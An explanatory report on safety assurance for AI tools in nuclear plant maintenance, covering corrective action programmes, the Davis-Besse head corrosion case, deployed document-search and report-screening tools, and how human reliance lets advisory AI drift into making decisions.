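# Safety assurance for AI in nuclear power and critical infrastructure maintenance

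## How nuclear plants are maintained and how safety is classified

Nuclear power plants, like power grids, railways and waterworks, have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in maintenance. The software sorts defect reports, monitors sensor readings for early signs of wear, and finds passages in manuals and old work orders. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that a sceptical outsider can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins before anyone relies on the system and continues for as long as they rely on it, because plants, data and software change.

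How much a mistake by such software matters depends on the work involved. Reports about an office chair and the reactor vessel both reach the plant as a few lines of text, but wrongly sorting the first does no harm, while wrongly sorting the second might have serious consequences.

### What the equipment is for

In an accident, a reactor's operators have to stop the chain reaction, keep removing heat (the fuel still produces it after shutdown) and keep radioactive material inside the plant. US law classifies the equipment a plant relies on for these purposes as safety-related. This includes the steel vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water and the pumps that would replace lost water. Other countries use similar classes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, uses the broader term "important to safety". The IAEA's *Maintenance,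 Testing, Surveillance and Inspection in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), a guide for operators and regulators, is intended to keep such equipment as reliable as its designers assumed.

Nuclear plants are designed with several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident, a principle called defence in depth. Three physical barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. Inspections, leak detectors and emergency cooling back them up. The added protection comes from the layers' independence. If two layers each fail once in 100 occasions, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000. If one neglected fault can disable both, the rate of joint failure rises towards one in 100.

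The licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, is legally responsible for the plant's safety. It remains responsible when a contractor carries out a repair or a vendor supplies the software used to prioritise it. The licensee runs the plant, while regulators inspect samples of the work and can order a shutdown.

### From a worker's note to a repaired valve

Suppose an operator on her rounds sees water dripping from a valve on the cooling line of an emergency pump. The leak is at the gland, the packed seal around the valve's moving stem. She writes a condition report, which plant workers use to record any defect, anomaly or deviation, however small. Such reports range from cracked sidewalks to conditions that may make operation unsafe, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a publication of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association.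 The reports hold so much information that plants need software to keep it in one place.

A condition report enters the corrective action programme, which ranks it, assigns it and tracks the repair or investigation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Corrective Action Program* defines the programme as the system by which a utility finds and fixes problems at the plant.

Under one plant's procedure, published by the NRC, the shift manager must be told immediately of any concern about equipment or safety. The shift manager, who is the senior operator on duty, must decide whether the pump can still do its job with the valve dripping, without waiting for the paperwork. If it cannot, the licence limits how long the plant may keep running without a repair.

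The problem report then goes through a slower review. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the software firm Nuclearn prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the usual steps. The operator's supervisor checks the report for accuracy and severity. A screening committee decides how significant the problem is and which department owns it, and a group of middle and senior managers reviews those decisions. If the committee finds a "condition adverse to quality", meaning a deviation or deficiency that could harm safety or undermine the plant's quality controls, the plant has to correct it promptly. If the condition is significant, the plant also has to look for the cause.

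A small difference in the facts can change how a report is classified. *KAA 688 Corrective Action Process* (2024), a procedure from the South African utility Eskom, classifies a leaking gland as a component failure if it needs new packing, but not as a failure if it only needs tightening. An operator who writes "gland dripping" may not know which repair the gland needs, and nobody can tell from those words.

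Repairing the valve involves a second process, work management, which the IAEA divides into six steps: screening, scoping, planning, scheduling, execution and analysis. A committee with members from operations, engineering, maintenance and logistics screens new jobs. It sets each job's priority by its safety significance and its effect on operation and emergency preparedness, and considers how the job may affect the estimated frequency of core damage. A planner then turns the work order into a package of instructions, parts lists and precautions. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a US government laboratory that works with the industry on automation, found that a routine package often costs tens of thousands of dollars in staff time, and that a plant carries out thousands of them a year.

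A scheduler finds a slot for the repair. Operators shut off the line and hand it over to mechanics, who repack the gland. A test must then show that the valve opens, closes and no longer leaks. Operations, not the maintenance crew, accepts the valve back into service. The owner of the condition report can then close the report.

If screening ranks a report too high, it wastes people's time and they notice, but a report ranked too low just waits. One example the NRC gives its inspectors is a ceiling leak in a vault where a plant stored records. Staff put containers under the leak and entered the problem in the corrective action programme. A year later the leak was still there, and the containers overflowed during a weekend rainstorm when nobody was there to watch them.

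Much safety-related equipment stands idle for most of its life, and an idle emergency pump that has failed looks the same as one that works. Plants therefore run surveillance tests, in which they start the pump at set intervals and measure its output. On average, a failure stays hidden for half the test interval, which is half a month for a monthly test and a year for a test every two years.

Other parts are too hot, too radioactive or under too much pressure for anyone to approach while the reactor runs. Workers maintain these during the refuelling outage, when the plant shuts down for some weeks to replace part of its fuel. The plant earns no money during an outage and the schedule is tight, so a job that isn't done then may have to wait for the next outage, a year and a half or two years later.

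### Davis-Besse, 2002

The Davis-Besse plant at Oak Harbor, Ohio, shows what routine maintenance records can contain. In its pressurised water reactor, water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. The bolted lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was made of carbon steel 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) thick, with a thin stainless-steel lining. Metal nozzles for the control rods pass through it. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves behind boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel quickly under the right conditions.

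Workers had recorded the signs of such a leak for years. The NRC's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* reconstructs them from condition reports, station logs and inspection videos.

| What workers recorded | How the plant treated it |
|---|---|
| Rust-coloured acid deposits on the head in the outages of 1996 and 1998, and far more in 2000, when people on the inspection video spoke of "mountains" | Staff blamed old leaks from flanges above the head and assumed that dry acid on hot steel did little harm. The 1996 report stayed open for nearly three years. Crews cleaned the head as a decontamination job and left deposits near the centre. |
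| Boric acid on the coils of the air coolers in the containment building | Crews cleaned the coils in November 1998 and 27 more times by May 2001. The responsible engineer requested the next cleaning as soon as one had ended. |
| Iron oxide and boric acid in the filters of the radiation monitors that help to detect coolant leaks | The plant changed the filters again and again, moved the sampling points and installed extra air filters in the building. |
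| Coolant leakage from unidentified sources, up about tenfold in late 1998 and still three to five times its old average after a repair in 1999 | The rate stayed below the licence limit of one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, and the plant did not press the search for the remaining sources. |

The entries concerned different equipment, and plant staff dealt with each problem where it appeared. The task force concluded that the licensee had treated symptoms without addressing their causes.

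Staff had the means to recognise the signs. In 1992 the same coolers had collected boric acid from a leaking joint in the pipework that vents the head. A 1995 industry guidebook listed air cooler performance as a way to detect small leaks. In April 2000 an engineer began a checklist, noted red-brown deposits as evidence of corrosion and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the form. A crew then washed the head with hot water under a work order that the plant closed as "performed without deviations". Deposits remained, and the task force found no record that anyone checked the centre of the head for corrosion afterwards.

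In early March 2002, during the next refuelling outage, a contractor was repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, although about 16 centimetres of solid steel should have held it upright. Staff cleared the deposits and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres) that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the stainless-steel lining remained, which was about 9.5 millimetres thick according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. It held, but if it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

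A single leak had weakened several layers of defence at once. It made a hole most of the way through the second physical barrier. It clogged the monitors that should have given warning, which were out of action hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. It also fouled the coolers needed to cool the containment building after an accident.

The task force also faulted the NRC. The NRC's senior inspector at the site had learned of the deposits in 2000 but neither followed up nor told his supervisor. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. In 2006 its operating company, the licensee, agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution and admitted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the plant's safety.

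The pattern was harder to see in 1999 than it looks in hindsight, because the people sorting reports had the relevant entries mixed in with everything else, while the task force knew which ones to look for. Better sorting alone might not have saved the head, since several of the people who saw the deposits understood that something was wrong. But the case does show that a record that reads like housekeeping can be evidence of damage to safety-related equipment, so software that only sorts such records is already handling safety information.

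### Three kinds of AI

*A Model-Based Approach to Extract Health Information from Textual Data* (Mandelli and Wang) divides data on the condition of a plant's equipment into numbers, such as pump vibration, and text, such as condition reports. Two of the relevant kinds of AI work on text and one works on numbers.

A text classifier sorts documents into fixed categories. Developers train it on old condition reports and the categories people assigned to them, and it learns which words went with which category. It then gives each new report a score, such as 0.7 for "condition adverse to quality". Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE* is a screener of this type and produces such a confidence score. Someone then has to choose a threshold. If the report of the dripping valve scores 0.7, it goes to the committee as a possible quality problem at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold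 misses fewer serious reports but sends people more harmless ones. The classifier can also repeat past mistakes, because its training treats past human decisions as correct. A classifier trained on Davis-Besse's files from the 1990s would probably have categorized boric acid on the reactor head as a cleaning issue.

An anomaly detector learns how sensor readings move together during a period of normal running, then predicts what each reading should be at any moment. Suppose a pump's load and cooling water temperature imply a bearing temperature of 61 °C, but the sensor reads 68 °C. The software raises an alert if the difference stays above a set limit. This can reveal wear long before the bearing is hot enough to trigger an ordinary fixed-temperature alarm. The alert does not identify the cause, and a faulty sensor can produce the same seven-degree difference as a failing bearing. *Technology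 Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues, 2024) drew on discussions with a large North American nuclear utility, where people regarded sensors as a major source of unreliable data and the detection software had trouble making diagnoses because of them.

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, notes that language models are the newest of the three in this industry. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write fluent answers to questions. On its own, however, it may write answers that are false, and it lacks information about a particular plant's valves. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy. When a mechanic asks how to repack the gland, a search program first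 finds relevant passages in the plant's procedures, manuals and old work orders. The model then uses these passages to compose an answer and can cite the documents they came from. The mechanic can check the answer against the cited documents, but it may still be wrong if the search returned a superseded procedure or missed a page containing a warning.

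## How AI tools have entered nuclear plants, step by step

In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced an agreement to install Neutron Enterprise, a language-model tool that searches documents, at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. PG&E called it the first such installation at a US nuclear plant. Atomic Canyon, a start-up from nearby San Luis Obispo, makes the tool. By August 2026 the company was offering an assistant to the whole North American nuclear fleet and developing an add-on that suggests why equipment has failed.

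### Diablo Canyon, 2024 and 2025

The preparation took most of a year, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*. Around January 2024, Atomic Canyon began downloading about 53 million pages from the NRC's public database. It used them to build FERMI, a family of models that turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for a leaking gland can also find a page about seepage at the packing. FERMI only finds passages. A language model then writes the summary and can introduce false statements.

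That spring Atomic Canyon opened formal talks with PG&E, and its staff later followed plant workers for a few weeks to see which tasks were slow. One was searching for information. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice-president, estimated that workers spent about 15,000 hours a year looking through databases, records and procedures, roughly the working time of seven or eight people.

PG&E introduced the tool in stages. At the end of 2024 it brought in eight NVIDIA processors, so that the software could run without a cloud connection and internal documents would stay on site. The first users searched only public regulatory documents. At this point the tool was meant mostly for paperwork, such as planning how to meet licensing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI* (2024). PG&E planned a second stage for the third quarter of 2025, in which more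 workers would get access and the tool would also search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports.

The two stages look much the same to a user, who types a question and reads an answer, but errors have different consequences. Licensing staff are usually the ones who receive a mistake about a regulation, and they have time to catch it, whereas a mechanic may receive a mistake about a plant procedure when about to open a valve.

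Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder and chief executive, considers document search safe because a worker who can't find something can go back to the old way of searching. That works when the search visibly fails, but a worker who gets a fluent summary of a superseded procedure has no reason to go back. Summaries can be wrong, as The Markup notes, but they don't change the source documents, so anyone who opens the source may still notice the error.

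PG&E aimed to cut search times from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, an article by the consultancy Verdantix, presents the same change as one the plant has already achieved. Even if it has, the figure measures how fast the search is, not whether it returns the right page.

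### The warnings of 2025

Tamara Kneese directs a technology programme at Data & Society, a non-profit research group. She accepted that a narrow document search could save time, but told The Markup that she didn't trust a plant to limit generative AI to one task. She also thought PG&E's ability to use it safely deserved more scrutiny. Dawn Addis, who represents San Luis Obispo in the state assembly, had many unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs. Scott Wiener, a state senator who had written an AI safety bill, welcomed the tool but urged caution about any wider use of AI for decisions.

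PG&E's Zawalick compared the tool to a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". Lauderdale said he did not want AI running his nuclear plant "right now". He said that as trust grew, Atomic Canyon would pick "other non-risky activities that will take off one-by-one". He agreed that applications that introduced risk would need guardrails and regulation, and he expected the industry's habitual caution to slow anything dangerous.

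Kneese and Lauderdale therefore both expected more uses, but they differed on whether the companies' own restraint was a sufficient safeguard. That depends on who decides that the next activity is "non-risky". If the maker and the operator decide, each step may look small compared with the one before it, and nobody may ever review the total change.

The first step received little outside review. Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that inspects the plant, learned of the agreement from media reports. Its representative joined two visits in December 2024 and January 2025, after which the committee called the plant's use of AI positive and had no safety concerns at that time. Users were still searching public documents when it reached this view.

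### A shared assistant for the fleet

The industry bodies NEI, EPRI and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) held a competition in 2025 to find a developer for a shared assistant, and chose Atomic Canyon, Lauderdale said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. US plants share reports of equipment failures and other events through INPO. The assistant is called the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA.

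In March, Austin (2026) presented *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* to the NRC. INPO sponsored the project and EPRI managed it. The three bodies sat on an oversight committee with five power companies, including PG&E and Constellation Energy, which has the largest nuclear fleet in the country. Austin labeled all the screenshots in his slides as unverified output.

After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced on 18 August that NIVA was available to plants across the North American fleet. It has two working parts:

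- The Knowledge Assistant answers questions in plain language from NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports, and cites the records it drew on.
- The Operating Experience Assistant searches event reports from other plants by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions about what it finds.

The second could help with problems like the one Davis-Besse had with its air coolers. An engineer who asked NIVA about boric acid on the coils might find the industry's guidance on small leaks, or a report from a plant with the same problem. Lauderdale told POWER Magazine that the industry shares such reports because, as he often hears, an accident at any plant is an accident at every plant.

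NIVA works from the industry's common documents. Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which it says connects to a plant's own licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). The company hopes NIVA will lead to more contracts like the one at Diablo Canyon, Axios reported. So a plant that signs up for the shared library may later adopt a tool that reads its maintenance records.

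Atomic Canyon called the pilot successful, but its announcement didn't include figures on how often the assistants answered correctly or missed a relevant report. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, wrote that field-testing at Diablo Canyon had proved the models could work without dangerous errors, but it gave no test results either. Without results, readers can conclude only that the pilot's sponsors were satisfied enough to continue, which is some evidence that the assistants are useful but rather weak evidence that they are safe.

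### From finding documents to proposing causes

The third part of NIVA will help with troubleshooting. Austin described it as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assistant will guide plant staff step by step through a technical problem and suggest where the equipment may have failed. Each suggestion will include citations so that engineers can check it against plant records before they start work.

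Austin's March schedule listed this module for the second quarter of 2026. At the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot "targeted for later this year". The pilot appears not to have begun by early October, although a restricted trial could start without public notice.

Citations offer less protection against mistakes in fault diagnosis than in document search. Suppose a pump bearing runs hot, and the assistant suggests a worn seal and cites three reports of worn seals causing the same symptom elsewhere. The engineer can confirm that the reports exist and describe worn seals, but the reports don't show whether this pump has a worn seal or a blocked oil line. She has to measure something or take the pump apart to find out, and if she checks the seal first because the assistant suggested it, she will take longer to find a blocked line.

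A competitor had already reached this stage. On 30 July Nuclearn (2026), the software firm that prepared EPRI's study of corrective action programmes, launched Equipment AI. It combines live sensor data with work history, operator logs, condition reports, procedures and design documents to help engineers diagnose equipment problems and tell nuisance alarms from real ones. Nuclearn said the product was running at several plants but did not name them.

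There is good reason to combine these records, because sensor data alone don't show what maintenance a machine has had. A seven-degree rise in a pump's bearing temperature may need a different explanation if mechanics changed the oil yesterday than if nobody has touched the pump for a year. But Nuclearn reported only that plants were responding to alarms and reaching diagnoses faster, again without figures, and faster responses could include real alarms wrongly dismissed as nuisances.

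Three weeks later, Nuclearn (2026) announced with the simulator maker GSE Solutions that it would use simulator data to build "AI-assisted operator decision support", among other features. The planned feature would extend the company's software from the engineers who maintain equipment to the operators who run the reactor.

### Sorting condition reports

Software for screening condition reports predates the Diablo Canyon agreement. Idaho National Laboratory's MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries) analyzes tens to hundreds of fields in each report, including the worker's free text, and ranks the report by importance. Ahmad Al Rashdan, who leads the work, said in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that his team had tested it against people and that it "outperformed the human every time".

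This is a developer's statement about his own system, and it needs a standard of comparison. If the correct answer is whatever the screening committee decided, the software can't score higher than the committee. If a panel of experts decided the correct answers afterwards, the result depends on who sat on the panel and which reports they judged. Since most condition reports concern minor problems, the software could also score well overall and still miss some of the few serious ones.

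Craig Primer, who directs plant modernisation research at the same laboratory, said in the same article that AI systems would keep a human overseer for the foreseeable future and that plants would not use them for safety-related functions. He compared them to a car's collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake, though he thought AI might eventually do the braking too. His limit on safety-related uses applies to the functions the software performs, so MIRACLE can still rank a report about a safety-related pump.

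The project began as a way to automate the analysis of condition reports and has since expanded to "other work decisions in a plant", according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

Nuclearn has reported a case in which its screening software automatically processed 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, or about 33,000, leaving some 5,000 for people. If "automatically" means that no person made the screening decision, the tool was deciding in most cases and advising in the rest. The 87% is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many reports the software handled correctly. If the software ranked one in a thousand of them too low, about 33 reports would be left waiting without anyone knowing they needed attention.

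### Sensors, welds and home-made agents

At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, Constellation worked with Blue Wave AI Labs, a software company, to detect sensors whose readings had drifted from the true value. An inaccurate flow or temperature sensor can make a reactor appear to exceed its permitted power, so operators reduce power unnecessarily. According to Verdantix, the software flagged badly calibrated sensors before this happened and avoided millions of dollars in lost generation. Constellation is extending the system to its other plants, with projected savings of $80 million over three years.

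Both figures are financial, and the $80 million is a forecast. Neither measures how often the software makes the most important error for safety, which is to flag a sensor as faulty when its reading is correct. A person therefore still has to test the sensor before anyone discounts its reading.

Blue Wave also forecasts thermal limits, the bounds on how hard a plant may work its fuel, for boiling water reactors like Limerick's. The IAEA gave the company, Constellation and Southern Nuclear an innovation award for this in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. The forecast helps engineers plan reactor operation, so it informs decisions that affect the fuel much more directly than a document search does.

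AI tools also help inspect welds. An inspector moves an ultrasonic probe along a weld and records the echoes, since a crack reflects sound. Most of the recording shows undamaged metal. Software can mark the stretches that look like cracks, and a qualified analyst then decides what they are. The analyst spends less time on the unmarked stretches, but any crack the software missed would be in one of them.

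Some plants buy a finished product, but Southern Nuclear's employees built their own tools, called agents, with Microsoft's Copilot software. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses across the company's plants, including maintenance planning, awareness of risk in maintenance jobs and "better-informed decision-making". One agent helps managers review a plant's performance figures. Others gather the information that planners, schedulers and technicians need for a job.

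The company reported these figures itself, and usage counts measure little beyond popularity. The number of tools may be the harder problem for whoever has to approve them. A vendor's product comes with a name, a contract and a start date, which give the plant occasions to review it. But if a planner builds an agent to collect past work orders, and a month later asks it which precautions the next job needs, the agent's task has changed without anything to prompt a review.

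### The fleet in October 2026

IEEE Spectrum reported in early October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI tools this year and that most accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. Accepting an offer may mean anything from a few trial accounts to daily use. Nuclearn told the magazine that it had more than 65 US partners, but not all of them are plants, since the total includes the reactor developer NuScale. In its July announcement, the company claimed working installations at "dozens of reactors" in the US, Canada and Britain.

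Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's co-founder, attributes the speed partly to the industry's ageing equipment and workforce, and partly to technology companies that want nuclear electricity for their data centres. Some of those companies have several interests in the field. NVIDIA made the processors used at Diablo Canyon, has invested in Atomic Canyon and is a partner in the Idaho project described below. These interests are a reason to seek independent measurements, though they don't make the reported results false. Standardised benchmarks would help. Nuclear News reported in September 2025 that nuclear AI still lacked them, and that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had agreed to work on them.

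IEEE Spectrum also wrote that the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon give their output to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The models don't operate equipment, but how people use their output varies a good deal, as the table shows.

| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Who acts on it | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron Enterprise | Public NRC documents, then plant procedures and reports | Search results and summaries | Plant staff who look things up | The content of the documents; plant equipment |
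| NIVA | Industry guidance and event reports | Answers with citations; later, possible causes of faults | Engineers and other plant staff | Plant equipment |
| Equipment AI | Sensor data, alarms, logs and maintenance records | Diagnoses and help with sorting alarms | Engineers | The equipment behind the alarm |
| MIRACLE | Condition reports | A ranking by importance | Staff who screen reports | Safety-related functions |
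| Nuclearn's report screening | Condition reports | Screening results, most of them automatic in the reported case | People, for the reports the software leaves to them | The repair itself |
| Limerick's sensor monitoring | Plant and maintenance data | Warnings about drifting sensors | Staff who check and recalibrate sensors | The calibration and the reactor's power |
| Weld inspection software | Ultrasonic recordings | Marks on possible cracks | Qualified analysts | The final verdict on a weld |
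| Southern Nuclear's agents | Work and performance data | Information for planning and review | Planners, technicians and managers | Carrying out the work |

Some entries in the last column follow from how the software works. For example, a search program with no connection to a pump can't start it. Others, such as Primer's exclusion of safety-related functions, are policies that the people who made them can change. Diablo Canyon's lack of a cloud connection is also a technical barrier, but it protects the documents' confidentiality and doesn't affect how much workers rely on a summary.

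Lauderdale's position had changed little. He told IEEE Spectrum that AI should not make decisions that could affect a plant's operation and that people would stay involved for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Meanwhile, his company had moved from searching public files to developing a diagnostic tool. Kneese had expected this shift and Lauderdale had announced it, and nobody has reported harm from it.

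### PROMETHEUS, a reactor run by AI

The most ambitious plan is PROMETHEUS, a collaboration that Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA announced in February 2026. It did not grow out of document search. POWER Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* described it as the laboratory's first demonstration of an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI. PROMETHEUS covers the design, licensing, manufacture, construction and operation of reactors. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science and energy.

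The laboratory wants to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. It plans to do so with "human-in-the-loop" workflows, in which people take part in decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment*. This seems to conflict with the idea of an autonomous reactor, which would adjust itself without waiting for a person. Both descriptions could be accurate if people approve each step of a design or licence application while software controls the reactor in the demonstration. The descriptions don't specify which control actions, if any, would need a person's approval.

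HGP Intelligent Energy, one of 25 commercial partners, lists halving the operating staff among the government's targets. A plant could reach that target by automating routine readings and paperwork, leaving the remaining operators more time to supervise. But the cuts could also leave half as many people to check more automatic decisions. HGP's contribution includes a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of a real reactor, which the company expects to support a smaller staff.

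In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected PROMETHEUS for $60 million over three years, the largest award among nearly 300 projects (World Nuclear News, *Prometheus project selected for federal support*, 2026). HGP puts the partners' commitments at more than $250 million. Work on automatic control is also under way with Microsoft, and *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes the company's partnership with the department. The AI-run reactor is still at the planning stage.

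In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University in Indiana adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States according to Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. This is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether AI could run a power plant, but it is only weak evidence that it could, because the reactor is a small research model that generates no electricity and automatic control does not have to involve machine learning.

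## Why an advisory tool can end up making decisions

Most of the AI tools now in nuclear plants are advisory, meaning the software informs or recommends and a person decides. That division can shift through role growth, which is the widening of a tool's task, or of the authority its output carries, after its introduction. The task widens when someone adds a feature or a data source, as Atomic Canyon did in going from document search at Diablo Canyon to NIVA's planned help with troubleshooting. Authority can widen without any change to the software, because the people who receive its output gradually stop questioning it. A new feature has a release date and usually a contract, but nobody records when a screening committee stops reading the reports that the software ranked low.

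Several mechanisms can lead people to let an advisory tool make decisions. Experimenters have measured some of them, mostly with doctors and pilots, but there is little direct evidence from nuclear maintenance. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews, attributes this shortage to how new such uses are. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for Idaho National Laboratory, found that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operations affect people's trust in language models. Each result from a hospital or cockpit therefore needs an argument for why it should hold in a nuclear plant.

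### What people no longer see

Suppose screening software receives 100 condition reports a day, passes 15 to the screening committee and files the other 85 as routine. The software then decides 85 of the 100 cases. If one of those 85 describes the first signs of a leaking nozzle, that report may wait for months. This mechanism follows from how the plant has set up the tool, so it doesn't need experimental proof. The proportions are close to those in the case Nuclearn reported.

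Software can also affect people who still look at everything. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They examined the same 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Stein calls this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because they treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

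The study was small, and the experimenters deliberately filled the test set with software errors, so 39% is not an estimate of the rate in a clinic. But the task is similar to inspecting welds with software that marks possible cracks, and weld analysts are very likely susceptible to the same effect. The result applies less directly to condition reports, because reading a few lines of text is a different skill from searching an image.

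Sorting also changes people's expectations. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists get a pile with more cancers than usual, which may shift, without their noticing, how readily they call something abnormal. A screening committee that opens a folder labelled "probably routine" may shift the other way and read each report less suspiciously. This is an inference, as no one appears to have tested it on plant staff.

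### How a recommendation becomes the default

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. One cause is the effort of correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they already viewed AI favourably. Many office systems make it easier to accept a suggestion than to change it. If a supervisor can accept a suggested priority with one click but has to write a justification to change it, the suggestion will stand in most doubtful cases.

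The best-known numbers come from radiology. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed software had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the experimenters had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

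| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its accuracy. The experiment did not use a real AI system, no patient depended on the answers, and a hospital would soon stop using software that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice even when they can see evidence against it, but it does not measure how often they do so at work.

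A radiologist can check a suggestion against the whole image, while a committee reviewing a condition report may have only the words "gland dripping", and so has less basis for objecting. The committee is better placed in other ways, since it has several members and no patient waiting, and it can phone someone who has seen the valve.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports similar behaviour among pilots, who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. In the hardest scenario, the system favoured Hanover, which the company also preferred, but the traffic situation was a reason to check before going there. Without AI support, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With a recommendation, six of eight did, and with two other forms of AI support, four and three of eight did. The groups were tiny, so although a recommendation increased the risk an estimated sixfold,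 the uncertainty ranges from roughly no effect to a 39-fold increase. An increase is believable mainly because so many other studies also found one.

Stein reports that in an older cockpit simulator experiment, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had told the researchers they would not. A plant faces the same problem when it promises its regulator that staff will treat software as advice only. A procedure in which staff agree to do so is also a statement of what they intend to do, and it predicts their behaviour about as poorly.

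Explanations and training, two common remedies, seem to offer limited protection. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, who diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced this effect, but it didn't eliminate it.

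Whether the adviser is a machine or a person may not matter much. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Plants have always had respected engineers whom nobody contradicts, but each of them works only one shift at one plant. The same software can give the same wrong advice to every committee that uses it.

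The clearest case outside the laboratory comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, and three people died. Stein summarises a later analysis that attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the classification, and traced that trust to training and organisational culture more than to individual crews. Maintenance staff usually have days to decide, where the Patriot operators had seconds or minutes, so the time pressure that produced those errors is mostly absent. But training and culture can create a habit of trust however much time people have.

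### Checking less as the tool proves right

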